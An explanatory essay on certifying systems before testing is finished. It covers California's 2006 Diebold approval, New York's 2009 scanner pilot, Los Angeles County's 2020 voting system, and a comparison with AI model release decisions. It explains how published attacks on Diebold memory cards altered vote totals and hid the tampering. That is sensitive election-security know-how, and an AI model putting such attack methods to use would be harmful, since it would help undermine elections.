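# Approval before testing is finished, in voting systems, other certified systems and AI model release

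## What certification with postponed tests means

In February 2006 California's Secretary of State, Bruce McPherson, approved two Diebold voting systems for that year's elections before the federal testing laboratories had finished a review he had requested the previous December, according to Government Technology's *California Secretary of State Grants Certification With Conditions for Diebold Voting Systems*.

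Approving a system before its tests are complete means letting people use it on the promise that a test normally done first will be finished by a later date. Governments have done this with voting equipment, medicines and at least one very large website, and AI developers face a similar choice whenever they release a model. Defenders and critics of the practice disagree partly because people use the word "certified" for systems about which they know very different amounts.

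### What a certificate is worth

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes testing from attestation. Testing produces information about a product. In attestation, someone then reviews that information and states that the product meets specified requirements. This statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity if the manufacturer makes it, and a certification if an organization independent of both manufacturer and user makes it. For systems that need official permission, certification has a narrower meaning. It is a formal finding by an authority that a system meets stated requirements and that people may use it.

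Sometimes one body certifies a system and another permits its use. For American voting machines, a federal agency, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), certifies that a machine conforms to federal guidelines, and state officials then decide whether their counties may use it. The EAC's *How Does a Voting System Get Certified by the EAC?* describes the federal process in twelve steps. The manufacturer registers and chooses an accredited laboratory, which it hires directly because the agency has no legal authority to collect testing fees from manufacturers. The agency must approve the laboratory's test plan before testing starts and its test report afterward. The laboratory then rebuilds the software in a trusted environment, so that officials can check later copies against it, and the agency issues the certificate.

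A voter cannot inspect a voting machine's source code, and few county clerks could, so both rely on the certificate. Under the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0*, the certificate records that an accredited laboratory tested one particular configuration and found that it conformed to an identified set of requirements. It is not a warranty. The value of a certificate depends on how much the standard covers and on the competence and impartiality of the assessors. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, which buyers cannot assume is electrically safe if the standard covers the cord but not the heating element. An unfinished test leaves a similar gap in coverage, and the person relying on the certificate usually cannot tell that it is there.

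Strictly speaking, a certificate with a required test outstanding is a contradiction in terms, and authorities have handled this in different ways. The EAC has an emergency procedure that lets a manufacturer alter a certified machine just before an election and have the alteration tested afterwards. The agency calls this permission a waiver, and the manufacturer must agree not to describe the altered machine as certified. In 2006, California used the term certification "with conditions". European law has a "conditional marketing authorisation" for medicines, which the European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation* defines as approval, on less comprehensive data than normal, of a medicine that meets an unmet medical need. All of these are conditional approvals, meaning permission to use a system subject to stated duties, some of them due later. Withdrawal means later ending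 or restricting an approval or a release.

### Four arrangements that look alike

A postponed test is one that is required for approval but that the authority moves to a date after use begins. Under the EAC's emergency waiver, for example, voters use the altered machine in November and the laboratory finishes testing it later. Until then the risk is unknown, because the test might find nothing or might find a problem that would have stopped the approval.

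With a postponed fix, the authority approves a system that it knows has a defect, on the promise of a later repair. California's 2006 approval also included a postponed fix. The state's advisers had found bugs in the Diebold software, and the state ordered the company to repair them later. Because officials know about the defect, they can choose a suitable interim safeguard, which is a procedure or restriction meant to contain the risk until the test or fix is complete. For example, if an attack starts with tampering with a memory card, it makes sense to require that nobody be alone with one. When a component hasn't been tested, officials don't know what defects it has, so any safeguard they choose is partly a guess.

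Staged release means making a system available to more users, or with fewer restrictions, at each stage. It controls risk through gates, which are decision points that a system may not pass until specified evidence is in hand. For example, an AI developer has a gate between two stages if it opens a model to a few hundred outside testers, and to the public only after studying what they found. If the model opens to the public on a set date regardless of what the testers found, there is no gate, and the staging only delays full release.

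Finally, an authority can add monitoring after testing is complete. Manufacturers of federally certified voting machines must report any malfunction in the field to the EAC within 15 business days, even though the machines have passed every required test. This is ordinary good practice. But when an official counts monitoring as a replacement for a missing test, that test is postponed with no due date.

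Some decisions fit more than one of these categories. Voting machines contain a cryptographic module, the hardware or software that uses encryption to protect vote data, which must pass a separate federal security review. A module that passes is "active" for five years and then becomes "historical". According to a 2026 newsletter from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC), nobody has re-checked a historical module against the newest guidance, but it is not necessarily unsafe. Federal reviewers have moved to a new version of their standard, and all modules validated under the old one were due to become historical by September 22, 2026. In *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026), the EAC agreed to consider such modules case by case in machines submitted before January 1, 2027, because it judged that replacing a module during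 certification takes too much time and money.

These modules passed a test, so they are less risky than untested parts, and the laboratory must still check how the machine uses them. But they have not had the check that the rules now call for, and they can no longer be submitted for re-evaluation. The memorandum sets a deadline for new applications, but none for manufacturers to replace modules the agency has accepted. It calls for a plan to move to newer modules only "if applicable".

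### Why deadlines force the choice

Nobody can predict exactly how long a serious test will take, because finding faults leads to repairs and more testing. Election dates are fixed, so when testing runs late, officials can delay the new system, keep the old one for another election, or approve the new one with some work unfinished.

In American elections around 2006, law and logistics made the first two options unattractive. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 had set federal requirements for voting equipment, and states that did not comply, including New York, faced legal action from the US Department of Justice, according to IT World Canada's *Diebold evoting machines certified in California*. California law required certification before purchase as well as before use. In a January 2006 letter that called the situation "dire", the Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk told the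 county's board that the office had negotiated a contract for upgraded equipment but could not present it until the state completed certification. Local officials also need time to learn a new system, so certification has to come well before election day. California's registrars wanted at least six months with a new system before a statewide primary, according to a newspaper report reproduced in kimalex's *More details on the Secretary of State's Diebold certification* (2006).

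Unlike a county with an election in June, an AI developer normally picks its own launch date and can postpone it, even though competitors and customers push it to hurry.

Postponing a test creates a second deadline, the date by which someone has promised to finish it. Slippage is how long a postponed test or fix runs past that deadline. No election or launch depends on the second deadline, which is one reason to expect it to slip more easily than the first.

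### The case for approving early, and the case against

The simplest argument for early approval is that people get the benefit sooner. For a patient with a serious illness and no good treatment, waiting another two years for trials may be more dangerous than taking a medicine that has been tested less. The European Medicines Agency grants conditional authorisation only when the benefit of having a medicine immediately outweighs the risk of having less data. Each authorisation lasts one year at a time, the agency reviews the company's outstanding duties annually, and the list of duties is public. The same reasoning can apply to equipment if the old system is worse than the new one.

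Another argument is that some evidence comes only from use. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model a regulator who learns whether an activity harms or benefits third parties, and by how much, only after a private party has undertaken it. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with experimentation*, analyze a similar problem in two phases. In the first, costly experimentation takes place before anyone adopts the activity. In the second, learning can continue during use, perhaps at a different pace, and the activity is withdrawn once enough bad news accumulates. If a regulator can learn quickly from use and withdrawal costs little, there is less reason to settle everything beforehand.

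Using a system reveals little about its security flaws, since a flaw that nobody has exploited leaves no trace. *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* (Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop, 2006), the report by California's advisers, described bugs that would have no effect unless someone deliberately tampered with a memory card. Functional testing would not have revealed them, and the team found them only by studying the source code closely. Ten trouble-free elections would not have been evidence that the bugs were absent. Use is much better evidence about a drug's side effects, which appear in patients whether or not anyone intends them, but somebody still has to collect the reports.

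In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, undoing an approved activity is costly, and they work out when a regulator should commit in advance not to reevaluate it. Both the regulator and the manufacturer know that a county that has bought machines, trained its poll workers and scrapped its old equipment cannot easily give the machines up a month before an election, whatever a late test reveals.

Approval before testing is finished weakens the manufacturer's incentive to finish. Before approval, the manufacturer cannot sell until the test is complete, so it has a strong reason to hurry. After approval it can already sell, and the remaining test can cost it money and reveal problems but can hardly benefit it. Unless the approval expires automatically, the regulator has to confront the manufacturer to enforce the promise to finish. The people exposed to the unknown risk are often not the people who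 accepted it. Voters, for example, have no say in which scanner counts their ballots, whereas a patient can at least talk to a doctor about an experimental drug.

Which side prevails in a particular case depends on how the cost of waiting compares with the cost of being wrong, and five questions bring out most of what one needs to know:

1. What evidence was missing when the authority gave its approval?
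2. Who was exposed in the meantime?
3. What interim safeguard applied?
4. What followed automatically if the deadline was missed?
5. Could anyone reverse the use, or its effects?

The EAC's emergency waiver is an example of certification with postponed tests. It exposes voters in one federal election to a modification of an already certified machine before a laboratory has fully tested the change. The laboratory must first do as much of the testing as time allows and give a schedule for the rest. The other safeguards are mostly paperwork: the manufacturer attests that the change works properly, the state's chief election official signs a statement that the machine cannot go into service without the change, and the manufacturer reports any failures within 60 days of the election.

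The fourth answer is the most instructive, because the waiver expires 60 days after the election even if the test is unfinished. If testing runs past that date, the manufacturer loses its permission without the agency having to act. The procedure is weaker on the fifth question. The machine goes out of use when the waiver lapses, but the election has already taken place by then, and a performance report can include only the failures that somebody noticed.

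### How developers test and release an AI model

An AI model's developer usually both tests the model and decides whether to release it. Before release, and often during training, the developer runs pre-deployment evaluations, which test the model's capabilities, behavior or safeguards before users get it. Some measure dangerous skills. An uplift trial, for example, measures how much access to the model helps novices with a task such as planning the production of a biological weapon. Evaluators try to elicit the model's full capabilities, since a test that elicits too little makes the model look safer than it is. Post-deployment evaluation is testing or monitoring after users have the model.

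Many large developers have written down in advance what test results should trigger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' published policies as of December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, levels of skill at which the company considers a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and nine had conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model that reaches the "High" threshold in a tracked field such as cybersecurity must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. On paper, this makes deployment depend on the safeguards, but the company that wants to deploy the model also wrote the threshold and judges the evidence.

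Developers publish their results in a system card, or model card, which reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. In Carnahan and Phelps's terms, this is closer to a supplier's declaration than to a certificate. They note that such declarations generally suit products whose failure would do little harm, or markets with suitable penalties or a working way to remove bad products. The first condition hardly fits a model whose own developer has tested whether it could help with weapons. Whether a bad model can be removed depends on how the developer releases it.

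Under hosted access, the model runs on computers controlled by the developer or its partners, and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts, add restrictions overnight or switch the model off. These steps can stop further harm but cannot undo harm that has already occurred. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's weights, the large file of numbers that training produced. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the file, run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Theft of a hosted model's weights has much the same effect, and eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include measures to secure the weights. If a postponed test reveals a serious danger once copies are in circulation, the developer can publish a warning and stop distributing the file, but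 it cannot get the copies back.

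## California's 2006 approval of Diebold voting machines

The dispute that led to California's approval was over a few thousand lines of code that, according to the state, Diebold had never given to a federal test laboratory. On December 20, 2005, Caren Daniels-Meade, head of the elections division in McPherson's office, wrote to Diebold that the state was suspending its application until a laboratory had tested and certified the software on the machines' memory cards. She wrote that the cards had "unresolved significant security concerns", according to Route Fifty's *Calif. refuses to recertify Diebold voting machines*. Earlier that month, a consultant had changed the results of a mock election in Leon County, Florida, by altering a memory card. A Diebold spokesman objected that the test did not simulate real-world conditions, but the company promised to cooperate with California.

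California initially said it would not certify Diebold's voting machines until the laboratory had finished its work. Fifty-nine days later, on February 17, 2006, Secretary of State Bruce McPherson certified them even though the laboratory had not finished.

On December 28, Diebold asked CIBER, a company that tested voting software for federal approval, to do the code review that the state had demanded. McPherson also asked a team of computer scientists from his advisory board, working through the University of California, Berkeley, to examine the code. The advisers reported on February 14, three days before the approval, but CIBER's report is dated February 23, six days after it.

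### What the unreviewed code did

Diebold sold two kinds of voting machine. The AccuVote-OS was an optical scanner that read paper ballots marked by hand. The AccuVote-TSx was a touchscreen that recorded votes electronically and, after a retrofit, also printed a paper record for the voter to check. A program called GEMS, on a computer at the county's election office, prepared each election and added up the results.

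Removable memory cards carry data between the machines and GEMS. Before an election, the county loads each card with the races and candidates. On election day the card stores the votes, and afterwards officials take the card, or the whole machine, back to a central office to be read. Each card also holds small programs, written in Diebold's AccuBasic language, that print the machine's reports. In the morning they print a "zero report", meant to prove that the machine holds no votes yet, and in the evening they print the totals. The machine's permanent software includes an interpreter that runs these programs. This interpreter was the main part of the code that the laboratories had not properly reviewed.

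Harri Hursti, the consultant in Leon County, had shown one way to abuse this design. He put false starting values in the scanner's vote counters and rewrote the report program so that it printed zeros anyway. He needed no password, encryption key or access to GEMS. Each counter rolled over to 0 after 65,535, so a candidate whose counter started at 65,526 began the day ten votes behind. Diebold's programmers had guarded against rollover by limiting the scanner to 65,535 ballots, but that works only if every counter starts at zero, which the scanner did not check. Wagner and colleagues confirmed from the source code that the attack worked.

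They then found more dangerous weaknesses in the interpreter itself. It was written on the assumption that every program on a card came from Diebold's compiler, which translates AccuBasic into the form the machine reads and produces well-formed programs. But anybody who can edit a card can write a malformed program by hand. Several of the bugs allowed such a program to write data past the end of the memory set aside for it, overwriting adjacent data. By choosing what to write carefully, an attacker could replace the machine's instructions with his own and then control the vote totals, the candidates' names and the printed reports.

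A functional test never triggers these bugs. The laboratory runs a mock election on cards made with Diebold's ordinary tools, so the interpreter never receives a malformed program, and the machine counts correctly no matter how many ballots the testers feed it. California's "volume test", which put machines under the load of a busy election day, would not have exposed the bugs either.

The advisers had access to the source code for about four weeks. Three members read all 1,838 lines of the scanner's interpreter together and ended up with 16 security bugs, ten of which also appeared in the touchscreen's version. They then ran a commercial bug-finding tool, not expecting it to add anything. The second warning they checked was a real vulnerability that all three had missed. They concluded that other bugs probably remained.

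The team had no voting machine, so they reproduced one of the attacks, chosen more or less at random, on an ordinary computer running a slightly modified copy of the interpreter. They relied on their judgment for the other fifteen, some of which might not have worked on a real machine.

### Why only paper would show tampering

An attacker who controls the machine can also erase the evidence of tampering. His software could wait until evening, check the totals, change them only if his candidate was losing, and then overwrite itself on the card with a legitimate program. The county would collect the cards, add up the results and see nothing unusual.

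An attacker who tampers with the scanner cannot change the ballots that voters marked, so a full recount would reveal and correct any false total. California required a hand count of 1 percent of the paper ballots. This is a good defense against an attack on many machines but a weaker one against an attack on a single precinct, which a 1 percent sample would probably miss.

The touchscreen's paper record is less reliable because the machine prints it. Hijacked software could print extra records while nobody was voting, or print two copies of one voter's choices. Wagner and colleagues could not find a realistic way to swing a typical election with such an attack without anyone noticing. Voters would see missing records, poll workers would hear the noisy printer, and the number of records would not match the number of people who had signed in. But if officials detected an attack, they would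 have no trustworthy record of the votes, and in the worst case the county would have to hold the election again.

### The case for "manageable"

The advisers still judged the problems "manageable". All the attacks required unsupervised access to a memory card, which counties could prevent. Each bug could be fixed by changing only a couple of lines of code, and the team thought a programmer could repair both machines in a few hours. Apart from the bugs, they found the interpreter clean and well organized. The AccuBasic language was deliberately limited, and once the interpreter worked properly, it could read vote counts but not alter them.

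They suggested these interim safeguards:

- Nobody should be alone with a scanner's memory card. Each card should have a permanent serial number, a written record of everyone who handled it, and a numbered tamper-evident seal whenever it left the hands of county staff.
- If control of a card lapsed, two people should be present while it was erased.
- Counties should train poll workers to check the seals and report problems.
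- Every county using touchscreens should replace the factory encryption key with a secret one of its own.
- Counties should strictly limit access to GEMS, because somebody with access to it could corrupt every card at once.

McPherson required any county that used the machines in 2006 to follow the advisers' procedures. He also ordered Diebold to make all the long-term programming changes the advisers had recommended and to submit the new software for federal testing and state certification. Those changes included fixing the bugs, closing the vulnerability that Hursti had used, and rewriting the interpreter so that it no longer trusted the contents of a card.

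Government Technology reported that McPherson's office answered the complaint that the state had skipped a test by arguing that the Berkeley team had examined the same issue it had sent to the federal laboratory. This was largely true, and the Berkeley review was probably the better of the two. On this view, the state had replaced the missing test rather than postponed it. But the Berkeley review found serious defects, and the state postponed the fix, so the argument for approval depended on the safeguards and on Diebold's promise.

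The advisers also hedged the word "manageable" more than the announcement did. They wrote that procedures might contain the risk in the short term, "especially for local elections", and that it would be safest not to use the scanner widely until Diebold had fixed it. California was about to hold a special congressional election in San Diego in April, a statewide primary in June and a general election in November. Eighteen of its 58 counties had used earlier Diebold systems in 2005.

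The state didn't insist on the repair first because San Diego was due to vote within about two months. Even if the repair took only a few hours, the repaired software counted as new, so it had to go back to the federal laboratory and then through state certification. This process was meant to keep bad code out of elections, but it also made bad code slow to replace.

Government Technology's account of the announcement gives no deadline for the promised repair and no penalty for missing one. Diebold also had a poor record of fixing known flaws. The touchscreen's factory encryption key was the same in every machine in the country. Douglas Jones, a computer scientist, had found it and told the vendor in November 1997, and four other researchers published it in July 2003. Wagner and colleagues found it still in the code in 2006. They had thought the company had dealt with the flaws from those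 earlier studies, and called the lapse "hard to understand".

The 2002 federal standards generally prohibited interpreted code, and AccuBasic programs are interpreted code. The advisers thought Diebold's design could comply only if the company removed the interpreter or the federal government changed the standard. McPherson's office maintained that both machines complied with federal and state law.

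### The laboratory's late report

CIBER's *Diebold Election Systems, Inc. Source Code Review and Functional Testing* (2006) covered the same interpreter and reported three security vulnerabilities, while the Berkeley team reported 16. One requirement on the CIBER reviewers' list was that no AccuBasic program should be able to change votes or otherwise compromise an election, even if the program was malicious and even if officials had not followed election procedures. CIBER found three violations of this requirement, on both machines.

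CIBER's conclusions were milder than that finding would suggest. It said the touchscreen appeared "ready for an election" because the machine checked its files and would detect a tampered one. The scanner would be secure enough once Diebold corrected the code and someone rechecked it. Existing scanners would also be safe if counties could keep a trusted chain of custody over the cards.

Neither of CIBER's conclusions is very convincing. The machine was required to be safe even when procedures fail, but CIBER excused the scanner's failure by citing a procedure. Its confidence in the touchscreen depended on a check that, as the Berkeley team had shown, gave no protection in any county that kept the published factory key. CIBER did recommend fixing the scanner's code and testing it again before use, which is roughly the advice a cautious regulator would have wanted before approving anything.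 But it gave Diebold this advice six days after the approval, which remained in effect.

The Election Assistance Commission took over federal oversight of voting-system laboratories in 2006 and refused CIBER interim accreditation because the company could not document that it had carried out all the required tests. Hoke and Kettyle (2007), in *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System*, found that none of CIBER's reports on the Diebold system described its methods, tests or results in enough detail for a reader to judge whether the system met the federal standards. CIBER's report on the system's software and documentation was only 16 pages long, although it was for a federal qualification that covered far more than AccuBasic. The reports by Wyle, the laboratory that tested the hardware and firmware, were reasonably thorough.

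CIBER's neglect of security was common among certification companies. Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008), who took part in later state reviews, wrote that these companies had mostly tested whether voting systems worked and were usable, and had done no substantial security testing. The stronger criticism of McPherson is that he had his advisers' report and approved the machines before Diebold had acted on it. The criticism that he should have waited for the federal test is weaker, because waiting another week would have given him a report that missed most of the bugs his advisers had already found.

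### What the state found in 2007

Debra Bowen succeeded McPherson in January 2007 and commissioned the University of California to examine the voting systems of three manufacturers, Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. The project became known as the Top-to-Bottom Review. In *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, Wagner writes that he supervised the study of source code and documents, while Matt Bishop, another of the 2006 advisers, supervised the accessibility study and the "red teams", which tried to break into the systems as attackers would.

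Seventeen months after the team had estimated that the repair would take a few hours, the promised fix had still not reached the software certified for California's elections. The list of certified Diebold software that the state gave the reviewers included version 1.96.6 for the precinct scanner and 4.6.4 for the touchscreen, the same versions in which the advisers had found the 16 bugs in early 2006. The state had used this software in a primary and a general election in the meantime.

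In July 2007, *Software Review and Security Analysis of the Diebold Voting Machine Software* (Gardner, Yasinsac and colleagues, 2007), a study for the state of Florida, examined newer versions of the software, 1.96.8 for the scanner and 4.6.5 for the touchscreen. It found that Diebold had fixed many of the earlier flaws but that significant ones remained. For example, someone who could put an unofficial memory card into a running scanner before voting began, perhaps while machines sat in polling places overnight before an election, could still manipulate votes. The improved software was not on California's certified list at the time, so the fixes had not reached the machines that Californians voted on.

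The California source-code team examined much more than the memory cards and reached a much harsher conclusion. Rubin (2007), in *California source code study results*, quoted its main finding, that the technological controls in Diebold's software "do not provide sufficient security to guarantee a trustworthy election". Rubin, one of the researchers who had published the encryption key in 2003, thought that the reports should end the use of all three manufacturers' machines in public elections. In further extracts, quoted in CTVotersCount's *Diebold Source Code*, the team found the system vulnerable to malicious software, viruses and dishonest insiders, and noted that earlier studies had already identified many of these weaknesses. A breach in one part could spread to the rest because the system lacked internal barriers. The team concluded that the safest repair was to redesign the system.

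David Wagner, the first author of the 2006 report, also led that team. The conclusions went from "easily fixable" to "redesign it" mostly because he was asked to look at different things. In 2006 his group was asked a narrow question about memory cards and had no source code for GEMS. The group disclosed these limits and warned that anyone with unsupervised access to GEMS could compromise an election. Officials then used the answer to that narrow question to support approval of the whole system. The 2006 team also thought a virus that spread between machines on memory cards was possible but unlikely in the near term, and said that judging the risk would require experiments on real systems. In 2007 the reviewers listed susceptibility to viruses among the main vulnerabilities.

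The 2007 review also produced evidence about the interim safeguards. The source-code team wrote that the security of an election on Diebold equipment depended almost entirely on election procedures, and worried that officials would not follow them perfectly every time. Hoke and Kettyle found that the security policies in Diebold's customer manuals were considerably weaker than those it had given CIBER for federal testing. A county official who followed the manual carefully could therefore fail to meet the conditions under which the laboratory had tested the system. The manuals also recommended some precautions without explaining their purpose. Hoke and Kettyle found numerous differences between the system Diebold supplied for the review and the configuration California had certified, including an uncertified component and security settings that were largely switched off.

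### The manufacturers' objection

Blaze, who led the study of Sequoia's source code, noted at the time that the manufacturers criticized the review as soon as the red teams published their findings. The manufacturers mainly objected that the conditions were unrealistic, because the reviewers had source code, machines and weeks of uninterrupted time in a laboratory, while a real attacker would face locked storerooms, seals and poll workers.

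The objection is partly right. A laboratory study can establish what a capable attacker could do, but little about how likely anyone is to try or to get past the people guarding the equipment. That does not make the access unfair. Wagner and colleagues had already explained in 2006 that they assumed an attacker who knew the code, as is standard, because code is almost impossible to keep secret from a determined attacker. Hursti had altered a mock election using only a memory card. The people best placed to attack a voting system include those who work with it, whose jobs take them past the locks and seals.

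The reviewers lacked some material that an insider would have had. The source-code team never received several components of the Diebold system. Hoke and Kettyle had no logs from real elections and no record of the problems counties had reported. For most of their review, they also lacked the technical files that Diebold had submitted for federal testing. Two of those files arrived on July 13, a week before their report was due. With more access, the reviewers might well have found more.

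### Withdrawal, and the six-month rule

On August 3, 2007, Bowen withdrew approval of the Diebold system and in the same decision approved it again on stricter conditions, leaving the software in place. The California Secretary of State says the change strengthened security requirements and conditions of use, and lists new rules for hand-counting ballots after elections among the measures that followed.

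Bowen timed her decision so that it would apply to the state's presidential primary on February 5, 2008, six months and two days later. Under California law, if the Secretary of State withdrew approval of a voting system, counties could still use it in any election held within the next six months. If she had waited until the following week, counties could have used the machines in the primary under the old approval.

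Such a rule protects counties, which need time to find other equipment, print different ballots and retrain their staff. But it also removes most of the effect of a test that finishes after approval. CIBER delivered its report on February 23, 2006. Even if the report had found serious flaws and McPherson had withdrawn his February approval that same day, an ordinary withdrawal could have affected only the November election, not San Diego's special election in April or the statewide primary in June.

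California has since written conditional approval into its election law. Under *California Statutes § 19201 Conditional approval* (2024), a provision that took effect in 2014, the Secretary of State may conditionally approve a system that has lost its certification after a state review, or a certified system that its maker has modified to meet new standards or laws. Bowen faced the first of these situations in 2007. The Secretary may withdraw a conditional approval at any time, following the procedure for state reviews. The state has continued to approve equipment with conditions, as it did for Los Angeles County in 2020.

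McPherson's conditional approval of the Diebold system lasted more than thirteen years. Bowen's office revised the terms in October 2007 and again on December 31, 2009, by which time Diebold had renamed its voting-machine business Premier Election Solutions. According to the California Secretary of State, all of Premier's previously certified systems lost their certification as of August 27, 2019.

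In Texas the same release, GEMS 1.18.24, remained approved until September 1, 2026. The Texas Secretary of State (2026) suspended it after Liberty Vote, the company now responsible for it, declined to submit it for a new examination. The state had asked for the examination because a new law prohibited machines that record votes directly, as Diebold's touchscreen does, and because nobody in Texas still used the system, rather than because of the 16 bugs.

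## Voting machines approved with known defects in New York and Los Angeles

New York had to obey the same federal law as California, but for three years it refused to approve any vote-counting machine that failed its tests. By the summer of 2009 none had passed, and the state had not replaced its mechanical lever machines. Its Board of Elections then proposed to use new machines in elections before certifying them, and a federal judge agreed.

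In *New York's New Plan for Deploying Optical Scanners*, Theisen (2009) blames the delay on both the laboratories and the machines. New York replaced its first laboratory, CIBER, after learning that federal officials had found its testing deficient. The second, SysTest Labs, lost its accreditation in October 2008 and regained it in March 2009. Meanwhile, the laboratories had found hundreds of problems in one of the two candidate scanners, the ImageCast from Sequoia and Dominion, and had not begun testing the other, the DS200 from Election Systems & Software (ES&S). Theisen wrote for an advocacy group, VotersUnite.Org, and opposed the board's plan.

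### New York votes first and certifies later

Judge Gary Sharpe approved the plan on June 4, 2009. Counties that volunteered would count votes with uncertified scanners in that year's primary and general elections, in what the board called a pilot program. The board would finish testing both scanners by mid-December and certify them on December 15, and the whole state would use them from September 2010. Forty-five of New York's 62 counties volunteered, and 18 of those volunteered to use the scanners at every polling place.

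Normally a state certifies a machine before a county buys it, checks the delivered units and holds an election with them. Under New York's plan, the counties would order most of their machines and hold two elections with them before the state certified anything. Theisen also raised a more serious objection, that the plan set a date for certification but made no provision for a machine that failed. By December the counties would have spent their money and trained their staff, so the board would find it very hard to refuse certification. According to *NYS Certifies Non-Compliant Voting Machines* (Stanislevic, 2009), the board had also agreed on the December date with the US Department of Justice in court.

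The plan had some merit, because counties would get some practice before 2010 and the scanners read paper ballots, which officials could recount. But it was very large for a pilot. A coalition of civic groups asked the state to limit it to 10 percent of the registered voters in each county and to count every scanned ballot by hand on election night. The hand count was the better idea, because it would have both protected the results and measured the scanners' accuracy.

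Erie County had planned a small pilot of ES&S scanners for March 2009 in eight villages, four of which had no contested races. ES&S withdrew less than two weeks before the vote. The county later entered 248 of its 625 polling places in the state's program.

### The miscount in Erie County

In the November election, scanners in one legislative district in Erie County reported false results. Douglas Kellner, co-chair of the state board, told a State Senate committee on November 12 that whoever programmed the election had marked two different candidates as the same person, so the system counted their votes as if voters had chosen one person twice. Officials noticed that the results looked implausible and eventually corrected them. Stanislevic writes that the scanners had reportedly failed the county's own test before the election, and that officials used them anyway.

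Stanislevic, who thought New York had no need to give up its lever machines, calls this "vote switching", but Kellner's testimony describes a clerical mistake. Certification would not have prevented it, because a laboratory tests a scanner with a correct set-up, and a certified scanner would also have followed the county's wrong instructions. The county's own test was the right safeguard, and if Stanislevic is correct, it caught the mistake but people ignored the result.

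The chair of the Senate committee took a much more favorable view of the pilot in *Statement from New York State Senate Elections Committee Chair Joseph P. Addabbo* (Addabbo, 2009). He said 47 counties took part. He acknowledged that the layout of polling places had caused complaints about privacy and that some poll workers had struggled with the machines, but he considered these problems easy to fix. He also said that audits had shown the machines to be accurate, but he did not mention Erie County.

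### Certified but "non-compliant"

The board certified both scanners on December 15, as planned. An advisory committee had recommended this by ten votes to one after a meeting that excluded most of the public. According to an editor's note on Stanislevic's article, the board acknowledged that the machines were still "non-compliant" and, in a second resolution, told its staff to work with the two vendors until the machines fully complied. The note does not identify the unmet requirements or give a date for meeting them.

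Addabbo did not mention the non-compliance in his statement the next day. He said New York had tested these machines harder than any other state had tested its own. That may well be true, since a machine can fail a strict standard and still be better than machines that passed an easier one. But the "almost three years" of examination he described cannot apply equally to both products, because testing of the ES&S scanner had still not started in June and so lasted six months at most.

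Both accounts date from within a day of the vote, so they don't show whether the vendors finished the work or how the scanners performed across the state in 2010. The board had little leverage left with the vendors, because it had already certified the machines and the counties needed them by September.

### Los Angeles County's 35 conditions

Los Angeles County, the most populous in the country, designed its own voting system, called Voting Solutions for All People (VSAP). It began the project in 2009 because its existing system was nearing the end of its life, and it hired Smartmatic to develop the new one. In-person voters make their choices on a touchscreen ballot-marking device, which prints a paper ballot. The voter can check the ballot and then feed it back into the device, where it drops into an attached box. County staff later count the votes by scanning the paper ballots, since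 the devices do not count them.

California approved version 2.0 on January 24, 2020, 29 days before the first vote centers opened for the March 3 presidential primary. Unlike McPherson in 2006, Secretary of State Alex Padilla had the laboratory's results when he approved the system. According to KSL's *California OKs highly questioned LA County voting system*, the testers reported that "seals, locks, labels and sensors can all be bypassed". They could open the ballot box without leaving a trace, so an attacker could add or remove ballots. They could also start the equipment from a USB stick and access its data. Paper jams and misfeeds occurred at nearly five times the state's limit, as LAist's *State OKs LA County's New Voting Machines* reported. The limit is one in 500 ballots, so almost one ballot in a hundred jammed or misfed.

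Padilla attached 35 conditions. Some applied immediately, including approved locks and tamper-evident seals, tighter control of passwords, and instructions to voters on how to insert a ballot. The California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Alex Padilla Conditionally Certifies Los Angeles County VSAP System* (2020) lists three that had later dates:

- Within five months, the county had to submit programming changes to reduce jams and misfeeds, so that the state could test them in time for the November election.
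- Also within five months, it had to submit a plan for reviewing the "more" button, which voters pressed to see candidates who did not fit on the first screen. The city of Beverly Hills was suing over this design, which one of its councilmen said favored the candidates listed first.
- Within six months, it had to report on the status of encryption on the servers and workstations used to program and develop the system.

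All three dates fell after the primary. The encryption condition was also much weaker than the one about jams, because the state required the county only to write about its progress within six months, not to finish encrypting its disks by then. Full disk encryption scrambles everything on a computer's disk, so someone who starts the machine from a USB stick cannot simply read the contents.

Susan Greenhalgh of the National Election Defense Coalition told the Associated Press, in a report KSL republished, that the approval of Los Angeles County's system was "faulty at best and dangerously naive at worst". Padilla's spokesman replied that the county could meet or exceed the requirements. The Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk pointed out in *Secretary of State Approves Los Angeles County's Publicly Owned, Publicly Designed Voting* (2020) that the county had paid for its own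 attack testing beyond what the state required.

Smith (2020), in *Los Angeles County Voting Systems for All People (VSAP) 2.0 Certification*, objected more narrowly that the public could not see how the state and the county had resolved the testing laboratory's findings. Smith, an adviser to the group Verified Voting, had also been an outside adviser to the project and praised it. The laboratory's reports listed failures to meet requirements, but the state's staff report said that the system complied. The state and the county had negotiated over each finding before the staff report came out.

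### Why voters could ask for a pen

The county had wanted everyone to vote the same way, whatever their language or disability. Dean Logan, who ran its elections, compared a mix of machines and hand-marked ballots to "separate but equal." Padilla overruled him and required every vote center to give a hand-marked ballot to any voter who objected to the machine.

Many security experts regard hand-marked ballots as the only sure protection against hacking, because software cannot change what a voter writes in ink. If a touchscreen prints the wrong name and the voter does not notice, the paper is wrong too, and even a perfect recount will repeat the error.

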